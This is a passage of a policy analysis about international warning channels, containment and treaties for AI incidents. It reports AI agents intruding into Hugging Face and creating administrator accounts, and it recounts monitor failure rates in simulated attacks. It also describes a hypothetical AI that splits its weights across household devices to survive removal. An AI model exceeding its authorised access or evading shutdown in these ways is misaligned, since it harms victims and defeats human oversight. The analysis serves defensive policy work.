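Stolen credentials showed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, but not whether anyone had told them to attack. Evidence of intent would have to come mostly from the developer: the instructions it gave the agent, the settings of the test and the agent's record of its own reasoning. A hostile government might suspect the developer of forging these records. They would be more convincing if the developer had routinely deposited hashes of them with a neutral body, because comparing the records with the hashes would reveal any later changes.

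A government's behaviour can also support its claim that an intrusion was a malfunction. If it reports the intrusion before the victim finds it, stops the agent and hands over the addresses the agent used, it gives up much of what an attacker would want to keep. This isn't proof, because a state could order an attack, get what it wanted and then use the warning channel to call the attack a malfunction. That excuse would be less attractive if countries agreed in advance that the one sending the warning would pay for the damage, whatever the cause.

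### What earlier warning systems achieved

States have set up warning systems for nuclear crises, nuclear accidents and epidemics, and the United States and China have held regular talks about incidents at sea. These arrangements differ greatly in what they require governments to do.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | None. Either leader may send a message | None | Nothing to comply with, but both sides used it in crises |
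| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A radioactive release that could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | No state accepted responsibility for a release in 2017 |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A listed disease, or "yes" to two of four questions | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | Uneven. China took two days to answer a query in January 2020 |
| US-China military maritime talks, 1998 | None. Officials meet on a schedule | None | China called off the talks in 2022, and they resumed in 2024 |

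During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that opened in August 1963 was a teleprinter link, which gave both sides a written text to translate carefully. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. He explained an alarming movement before Soviet commanders had to guess its purpose. A government issuing a warning about an AI system would likewise need to explain alarming activity before other countries had to guess what it meant.

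A hotline does not oblige either side to use it, so in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. This agreement is probably the closest model for a rule on escaped AI agents, since it covers events that no leader ordered. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended this link to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia continued to deny any involvement, so the channel did not settle the dispute over who was responsible.

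Governments adopted the nuclear accident convention within five months of the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had said nothing to other countries until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state that has an accident must give the time, place and nature of the event, then details such as the likely cause, the amount released and the weather. The state can mark information as confidential. Every member must also name a contact point that is always available. An AI agreement could adopt most of this structure with different technical details.

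The convention has no penalties, and it is vague about when a state must notify others, which makes it easier to stay silent. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source. It is debatable whether the duty to notify applied at all, because the levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to endanger health.

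The International Health Regulations define more carefully which events states must report. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always on the list. For anything else, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. For AI, officials could similarly ask whether an agent acted without authorisation, whether it entered systems abroad, whether it is still active and whether it could copy itself. The Medicare breach would meet the first two conditions.

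Under the health rules, the 24 hours begin only when a government has assessed the event, so slow local reporting can delay a warning without the government missing the deadline. The WHO can also act on information from other sources, which partly makes up for this. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked China for details the next day and got them on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours.

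A right to ask questions would be valuable for AI too, because victims often notice an intrusion without knowing who is responsible, as Hugging Face did in July. The victim's government could send technical details to every member country, and each would have a day to ask its developers whether the AI agent was theirs.

States also need some protection when they report honestly. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. A government may not report an escaped AI agent if it expects other countries to respond with sanctions or a ban on its companies' products.

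The US-China maritime talks show how easily politics can interrupt communication between countries. Under an agreement signed in 1998, officers from both countries meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, after 20 months in which the two militaries had less contact while tension made an accident more dangerous.

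### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the talks did not lead to a warning system. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

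The idea came up again after the incidents of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security. Each government could interpret that condition very differently.

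Donald Trump and Xi agreed on a channel at their Washington summit later that week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry described the same two commitments but kept the term AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

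CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the United States and China also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on military crisis communications. An AI agent that entered a defence network could fall under both the AI safety channel and the memorandum, so the governments would need to decide which one to use. Trump made clear that he would limit what the United States shares, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

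By November, American officials said the channel was still being set up. Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

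Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and the United States had not yet published its own account. Bessent then announced on television that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it concerns what leaders may let AI decide and would not help either side recognise an accident.

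The channel therefore exists as a political commitment. Public statements up to late November did not specify which incidents would require a warning, how soon it would have to be sent, what it would contain or who the contact point would be. They also did not explain how a government would show that an intrusion was unintended. The two governments may have agreed on some of this privately. It would be normal to keep a crisis line's staff and equipment secret, but companies cannot report incidents promptly if they do not know which ones qualify.

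VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. The cancelled maritime talks are a reason to doubt this, although China would have more to lose by ignoring an alert about an agent inside its own networks than by skipping a scheduled meeting.

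Trump and Xi are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could make the channel more useful without an ambitious agreement. Operators of the US-Soviet hotline sent each other test messages every hour. American and Chinese technical staff could start with the same routine, then rehearse an alert about an invented intrusion.

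## Stopping a system that is already out of control

A government warned about an escaped AI agent still has to get somebody to stop it, and the agent may be running on machines owned by several companies in several countries. Security teams usually first confirm that the alarm is real, then contain the intruder so that it can do no more harm, remove it from every machine it has reached, and restore normal services. No publicly known AI system has yet escaped so completely that its owner could not switch it off. The evidence therefore comes from written plans, hosted models that their owner switched off, and malicious software that spread across many countries.

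### From alarm to recovery

In June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert, traced it to an authorised test and let the test continue. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the company now uses an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff might still have called the June alert a false alarm under the new rule, because they had traced it to an authorised test.

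Pausing by default also does nothing if the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks on its own monitoring system, ten times each. The monitor caught eight every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. METR spent three weeks attacking the same company's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

To contain the system, responders only have to stop it from acting and spreading while they work out what to do next; they don't have to destroy it. Removal takes longer because they have to find every copy, every stolen password and every account the system created. If they restore normal service before they finish, the system can use whatever they missed to start acting and spreading again.

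*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a May 2026 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, gives an example of how removal could fail. An AI system splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a simple program that follows the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing emergency measures, it reassembles the model. The revived model might run very slowly, but it would have learned from the first attempt. Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should restart in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to full use. The surest method is to replace the affected hardware, but he thinks nobody would choose this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's existence.

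Recovery must include repairing damage caused by the response as well as by the incident. Food deliveries, pharmacies and hospitals depend on networks and electricity, so shutting either down could disrupt them. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable.

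### What containment acts on

An AI system needs electricity, chips to run on and networks to communicate over. Gruetzemacher adds robots and factories, which would matter if the system could maintain itself without people.

Responders can act most precisely inside a data centre, where they can stop one job or cancel one agent's credentials without affecting other customers. Some companies already sell tools for this, such as a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a single agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Cutting a network connection is less precise. It isolates the machines and leaves their memory intact for investigators, but it also disconnects everyone else who uses that connection. Cutting the power is the least precise of the three and may not work quickly, because large data centres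 have backup generators that could keep the computers running after the surrounding city had lost electricity.

All these steps need the cooperation of whoever controls the equipment, which is why containment can fail if copies survive in a country that does not take part. Suppose a joint shutdown stops most of the running copies, and the survivors then multiply at a steady rate. The time they need to regain their original number is:

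time = doubling time × log2(1 / surviving share)

If 1 per cent of the copies survive and their number doubles every day (an invented rate), the system is back to its original size in 6.6 days. If only 0.1 per cent survive, it takes ten days. Cutting the survivors to a tenth delays recovery by only about three days, whereas stopping the last copy ends the problem. A real system would also need suitable hardware for each new copy. A non-participating country with few AI chips could shelter the weights but not run many copies, so participating countries would still gain a lot by keeping the system out of their own data centres.

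In 2024 the Center for a New American Security also proposed that advanced chips should work only with a valid licence, which the issuer could decline to renew. This would stop a stolen model from running on such chips anywhere in the world. Every country with access to the best chips would have to require the feature, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than today's versions.

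### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's framework first classifies a loss of control by its cause. In an accidental loss, agents may interact faster than people can supervise them or start coordinating in ways nobody planned, but none is trying to defeat its operators. In an adversarial loss, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to whatever responders do.

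One proposal for accidents is to use circuit breakers, which trip automatically at a preset limit and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. Nuclear reactors and electricity grids have similar devices. If the breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

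He recommends deliberate escalation against an adversary. Officials would approve each step, with more senior officials deciding on harsher measures, and would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. An automatic reset would be dangerous here because the system might wait for it.

The framework also sorts incidents into three classes according to how much disruption the response would justify.

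| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic shut-offs, isolation, human approval of some actions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, counter-AI |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks into sections | Shutting down networks and denying compute, together with other countries |
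| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting off power and factories, despite catastrophic damage |

Gruetzemacher says the harm that triggers a response should be roughly as large as the harm the response would cause. That rule needs an allowance for uncertainty. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, e is the probability that the measure works, H is the harm it would prevent and C is its cost, officials should act when:

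p × e × H > C

If pausing one data centre would cost $1 million and certainly prevent $1 billion of damage, the pause is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If shutting down a national network would cost $10 billion and have a 50 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, officials would need to be more than 20 per cent sure that the alarm is real. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why people should make the large decisions even if machines make the small ones. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could be catastrophic.

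This proposal is untested. The paper leaves out how to detect and confirm an incident and how countries would coordinate, and it says a usable version needs much more work. Responders may also be unable to tell in time whether they face an accident or an adversary. OpenAI's agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which fits the accidental category, but they also created administrator accounts and used them. A sensible compromise would be to trip the breaker at once, whatever the cause, and to assume an adversary when deciding whether to reset it.

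Circuit breakers also offer little help with another of Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, in which a society gradually becomes unable to manage without AI systems. No single event trips the breaker, and by then switching the systems off would itself be disastrous.

### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three extreme measures a government could take against a hostile AI system that had already spread around the world. Vermeer chose measures that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, and assumed a threat to human well-being and to the government's survival. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's reviewers, so it is not entirely independent of Gruetzemacher's own work.

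The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer doubts that this would reliably destroy the right computers. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls weakens it by a factor of about ten. Nobody can measure the real effect without setting off a weapon. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land could take about 150 explosions. The damage to power grids and communications might hurt people more than it hurt the AI system. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

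Shutting down the internet would cause less physical destruction, but it cannot be switched off from one place. It reroutes traffic when a connection fails, and its equipment belongs to thousands of organisations. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic and translate website names, and physically disconnecting the main exchange points. He thinks some of this may be feasible for a while. However, a capable AI system might still communicate without the services that make the internet convenient for people, and a complete physical disconnection is not feasible. Banks, emergency services and industrial plants would also lose connections they depend on. Copies of the AI system would remain, and responders would have to find them without using the internet.

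The third option is to release other software against the AI system. One kind would spread quickly and use up the computing power the system needs. The other would search for copies of the system and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would. A program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI system might itself be hard to control, while one with tight limits might lose. The defensive software's main advantage would be access to whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power one machine at a time. Gruetzemacher would use these tools to remove a rogue system rather than contain it, since they do not quickly cut off what the system depends on.

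Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI system that has already spread worldwide, and that preventing such a situation matters most. This is one analyst's preliminary judgement, made without experiments, and it depends partly on his choice to examine measures that one country could take alone. He says countries that had planned together could instead use quick local and national responses, and that cutting power to a known group of data centres would usually be better than a pulse. The formula above supports the same preference, because a measure that has a small chance of working and would do enormous damage needs near certainty and an extreme threat to justify it.

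### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A hosted model is much easier to stop. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. The company received the order by letter at 5.21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A day later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the models were off and that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

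The order took effect worldwide without any other government's agreement because one company controlled the service and one government had power over that company. An international body that wanted the same models stopped would have needed only that government's cooperation.

But the directive cut off many more people than it covered. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not demand a general shutdown. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. An emergency order aimed at a dangerous use would run into the same problem if the provider could not tell which customers the order covered.

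The evidence behind the order was also in dispute. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security concern and that officials had described the problem only verbally. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it had seen this method used only to find a few minor software flaws that were already known. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model under that standard. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. The company accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear legal process, but said this order did not follow one.

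The June case shows that a government can quickly withdraw a model that its owner still controls, but it is weak evidence about whether a government could stop one that has escaped. The same order would have had no effect on copies of the weights held by others, and a government without authority over the developer could have done little except block the service within its own borders.

Some American politicians want to make shutdown a legal requirement. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and his office's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic as reasons for it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the idea. A switch does create a new danger if hospitals and power companies depend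 on the model it shuts down, because anyone who steals control of the switch can attack all of them at once. An American law could require developers under American jurisdiction to build a switch, but not someone abroad who has a copy of the weights.

### What botnet takedowns achieved

The closest precedent for stopping software in many countries at once is the fight against botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal can control remotely. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

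Each computer infected with Conficker generated a list of 250 internet addresses a day and checked them for instructions. Conficker's author could work out the same list, register one of the addresses and wait for the computers to contact it. Security researchers also worked out the list and began registering the addresses first. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how one firm, Support Intelligence, registered 500 a day and initially paid for them itself. On 3 February 2009, 11 weeks after the outbreak began, researchers met the FBI, the companies that run domains such as .com and .org, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. The companies agreed to block the addresses directly, and ICANN agreed to handle waivers of any contracts that might have prevented this.

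Conficker's author responded within weeks. A new version would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over 110 domain endings, many of them run from individual countries. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, the defenders had less than three weeks to organise blocking in more than 100 countries. They largely succeeded, although some national operators refused to block anything without a court order. If each of 110 operators had a 99 per cent chance of doing its part on a given day, all of them would succeed on only about one day in three. But one missed address would have reached only about 1 per cent of the infected computers, because each computer tried just 500 of the 50,000 addresses.

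Nearly a million computers had already received the new version, which could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. The defenders kept the author from making much use of the network, but they had no power to clean other people's computers. Millions were still infected when the report was written. Private companies and volunteers did most of the work. Route Fifty (2011) reported the study's finding that the US government had contributed little.

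Police took the lead against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malicious software, including ransomware. In January 2021, after an investigation of about two years, authorities in eight countries jointly seized control of its servers. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, helped to organise the operation. Investigators used the captured servers to send infected computers a replacement file, which removed Emotet that April. By November the botnet was active again, rebuilt with help from another criminal network.

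| | Conficker | Emotet |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | More than 30 companies, registrars, universities and agencies | Police and prosecutors in eight countries |
| Legal basis | Mainly consent and contracts, with court orders in some countries | National criminal law and judicial orders |
| Time to organise | 11 weeks to the first joint plan, then under three weeks to extend it worldwide | About two years |
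| What survived | Millions of infected computers | Enough of the criminal network to rebuild within ten months |

Both operations worked by cutting the channel that carried the criminals' orders. An agent that relies on a hosted model has a similar weakness, because the provider can refuse its requests. An agent that carries its own copy of the weights can keep making decisions after responders cut it off. But it needs more powerful hardware than Conficker did, so responders have fewer places to search. Speed is the greater difficulty. Conficker's opponents had three weeks, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days.

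### What states would have to agree beforehand

Countries could save most of that time by settling the legal questions before an emergency. Each would need a domestic law that lets a named official order a data centre, cloud company or network operator to stop specific activity immediately, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards. The Conficker operators who waited for court orders may have been right to do so under their own laws, so asking them to hurry would not have helped. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its members to keep a contact point open around the clock and to preserve computer data quickly at another member's request, but it does not require them to switch anything off. China has not joined the convention.

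A treaty could build on this with an emergency pause. A member that finds a hostile agent would name the machines or accounts involved, and the host country would have to pause them within an hour unless it could show the alarm was false. The pause would end after three days unless the requesting country supplied evidence. This procedure would extend OpenAI's 30-minute rule across borders and would suit small, reversible measures. Governments might abuse such requests to interrupt a competitor's training run, so the treaty would need to limit the scope of each request and make the requesting country pay for unjustified ones.

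National leaders should still decide on larger shutdowns, but their officials could agree in advance on the order in which to disconnect things and on which hospitals, emergency lines and power controls to protect. Countries would also need to start disconnecting at the same moment. Conficker's author saw what the defenders were doing and changed the software, and an AI agent that could read the responders' messages might act before they did. This is another reason to give responders separate communications equipment, which they would need anyway if they shut down part of the internet.

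Deleting copies raises a separate legal problem. A warrant from a German court, for example, does not automatically allow police to change files on a computer in Brazil. Members could consent beforehand to a removal tool that all of them had inspected, on condition that it deleted only the named system and kept a record for investigators. They would also have to agree on who pays, so that an international defence does not again depend on one small firm's willingness to do so. Finally, they would need to agree on what checks must come before a restart, because a country that reconnected its data centres too early could reinfect the others.

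The agreement would give members no authority over a copy in a country outside it. They could share the evidence with that country's government, block traffic from its networks and refuse to rent it chips. Breaking into computers there to delete the copy would violate the country's sovereignty, and its government might see this as sabotage of its own AI programme.

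## Getting states to join, comply and stay

An agreement binds only the countries that join it, and those countries can still cheat or leave. No court or police force could make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. An agreement between them would last only as long as both governments thought they were better off keeping it.

### When cheating pays

A government that looks only at its own interests will cheat when:

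expected gain > chance of detection × cost of detection

The cost of being caught includes the penalties and any membership benefits the state would lose. Suppose a secret training run would bring a state $20 billion in commercial and military advantages, inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, and penalties would cost the state $40 billion. The expected cost is $12 billion, which is less than the gain, so the state cheats. The table shows how the result changes with other figures, all invented and in billions of dollars.

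| Case | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalties | Lost benefits | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 30% | 40 | 0 | 12 | Cheats |
| Better detection | 20 | 60% | 40 | 0 | 24 | Complies |
| Heavier penalties | 20 | 30% | 80 | 0 | 24 | Complies |
| Valuable membership | 20 | 30% | 40 | 40 | 24 | Complies |
| Decisive lead | 10,000 | 60% | 80 | 40 | 72 | Cheats |

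The three remedies have the same effect in the table but not in practice. Small hidden clusters limit how far detection can improve. Heavy penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, which may lose customers and suppliers. If a state thinks there is only a 50% chance that others will carry out an $80 billion threat, it will treat the threat as a $40 billion one. Withdrawing benefits is a more believable threat, because the countries that provide them usually save money by stopping.

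In the last row, being detected would have to cost the state more than $16.7 trillion to deter it, which is more than half of what the US economy produces in a year. Other countries would also need to be able to impose that cost. A state that gained a decisive lead before anyone noticed could ignore sanctions or threaten whoever proposed them, so detection would count only if it came before the state had that lead.

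It is uncertain whether any lead in AI would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defence. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others who expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But even a mistaken belief that a lead would be decisive would be enough to make a government cheat on an agreement.

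The belief that superintelligence is dangerous gives states a reason not to race. Suppose winning the race is worth $10 trillion to a state, and losing control of the system would cost it $100 trillion. If the state puts the chance of losing control above about 9 per cent, its expected loss exceeds its expected gain, even without penalties. Scher and colleagues therefore expect governments to accept strict limits once leaders understand the risk.

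This reasoning fails if the state expects a rival to build the system anyway, because it would then face the danger without any chance of the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this position with a nuclear standoff. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is greater than:

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 12 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, but 910 when it has a 10 per cent chance. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines to keep that chance low, which makes it safe for both sides to wait. The paper argues that a state which comes second in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at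 most mental tasks, would have no such means of retaliation, so waiting would be dangerous. The result depends on the paper's assumption that the winner would dominate completely.

### Inducements, sanctions and the case for a coalition

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit whose Technical Governance Team wrote the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. In a separate essay, MIRI responds to the objection that countries outside the treaty would carry on developing AI. It believes that superintelligence built anywhere with current methods would threaten everyone, so a halt by the leading countries alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, a company elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

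MIRI argues that a coalition could stop other countries from doing forbidden AI work without persuading all of them to join. If it included the United States, China and their close allies, it would control nearly every step in making advanced chips. Outsiders could not replace their existing chips as these wore out or became obsolete. The coalition would also watch how members used their own chips, so outsiders could not rent them for forbidden work.

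Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for permitted uses of AI. Richer members would offer technical help and share costs. The United States and China would do much of the early monitoring, sparing small countries without large intelligence services a heavy burden. Governments could also pay companies for chips or offer them cheap electricity if they moved their chips to monitored sites. MIRI would fund safer research jobs for former AI developers so that other countries would find it harder to recruit them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists.

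Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and would ban them from selling AI services to members. Without the ban, companies in those countries could undercut members' companies by ignoring the safety rules. Members could later add broader trade sanctions, freeze assets or refuse visas.

The draft has a separate procedure for members suspected of cheating. The accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and offer an explanation within five days. If the draft's governing council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions.

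MIRI acknowledges that outsiders could still hire a few leading researchers, host secret work for a member, or improve training methods until they needed far fewer chips. If an outsider seemed close to superintelligence, members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and join the race.

The coalition's leaders would be even harder to restrain. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement whose members cannot switch off one another's chips, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. China and the United States could sanction each other, but each depends on trade with the other. MIRI explains fairly well how the two could restrain everyone else, but the sanctions it proposes would be much weaker against either of them.

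### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for getting countries to join an agreement. Almost every country has joined, and Finke notes that none has withdrawn. Members have phased out nearly all the substances the protocol originally covered, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol cans.

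The protocol used trade to make staying out expensive. From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. Each country that joined left outsiders with fewer places to buy and sell, which increased the pressure on them to join.

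Trade restrictions alone were not enough to bring in China and India, which objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had largely caused. The original protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members added a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

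An AI agreement could use both trade restrictions and financial aid because chip production, like CFC production in the 1980s, is concentrated in a few companies. Members could refuse to sell chips to non-members or buy AI services from them, and a fund could pay for monitoring equipment and supervised compute in poorer countries. Exempting non-members that follow the rules from these restrictions would also help, since some governments might accept inspections but not want to join a coalition led by Washington and Beijing.

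But the Montreal Protocol required a much smaller sacrifice. Chemical companies could make substitutes that kept food cold just as well, and no country could hope to dominate its rivals by making more CFCs. Supervised compute would give a state useful AI, but not the more powerful AI it had agreed not to build. The protocol's incentives are much better suited to the cases in the table where the gain is $20 billion than to the case where it is $10 trillion.

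Cheating was also easier to find, because CFCs leave a trace in the air of other countries and an illegal training run would not. Around 2013, emissions of one banned CFC began to rise. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 after measuring the atmosphere, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

### How North Korea left the nuclear treaty

MIRI cites the severe sanctions against North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a country that breaks the rules. The draft treaty by MIRI's team acknowledges that those sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

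North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to examine two more sites. North Korea responded in March 1993 by announcing that it would leave the treaty. Members must give three months' notice (Finke lists six), and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice expired. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

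The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the old notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council then imposed sanctions. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal.

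The 1994 deal froze the plutonium programme for about eight years, so the inducements had some effect. But North Korea kept the reactor and about 8,000 used fuel rods, and could extract plutonium from the rods once the inspectors had gone. A state leaving an AI agreement would similarly keep its data centres unless the agreement said otherwise. It would also need much less time. North Korea took more than three and a half years from withdrawal to a nuclear test, while 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about three days.

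Their draft therefore requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing state would have to remove its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to cooperate. The draft describes three stronger options, though it does not adopt them:

- The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips.
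- New chips could need licences that several countries would have to renew.
- Members could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

These options would make withdrawal much less useful, but they would also give foreign governments power over computers that hospitals and banks rely on. A rival might use that power in an unrelated dispute. An owner might try to secretly disable the switch before leaving.

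Most countries with many AI chips have more to lose from sanctions than North Korea did, because they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both, while North Korea was already poor and isolated. Sanctions might therefore work better against them, but a rich country could also withstand sanctions for longer, and an AI project might need only months.

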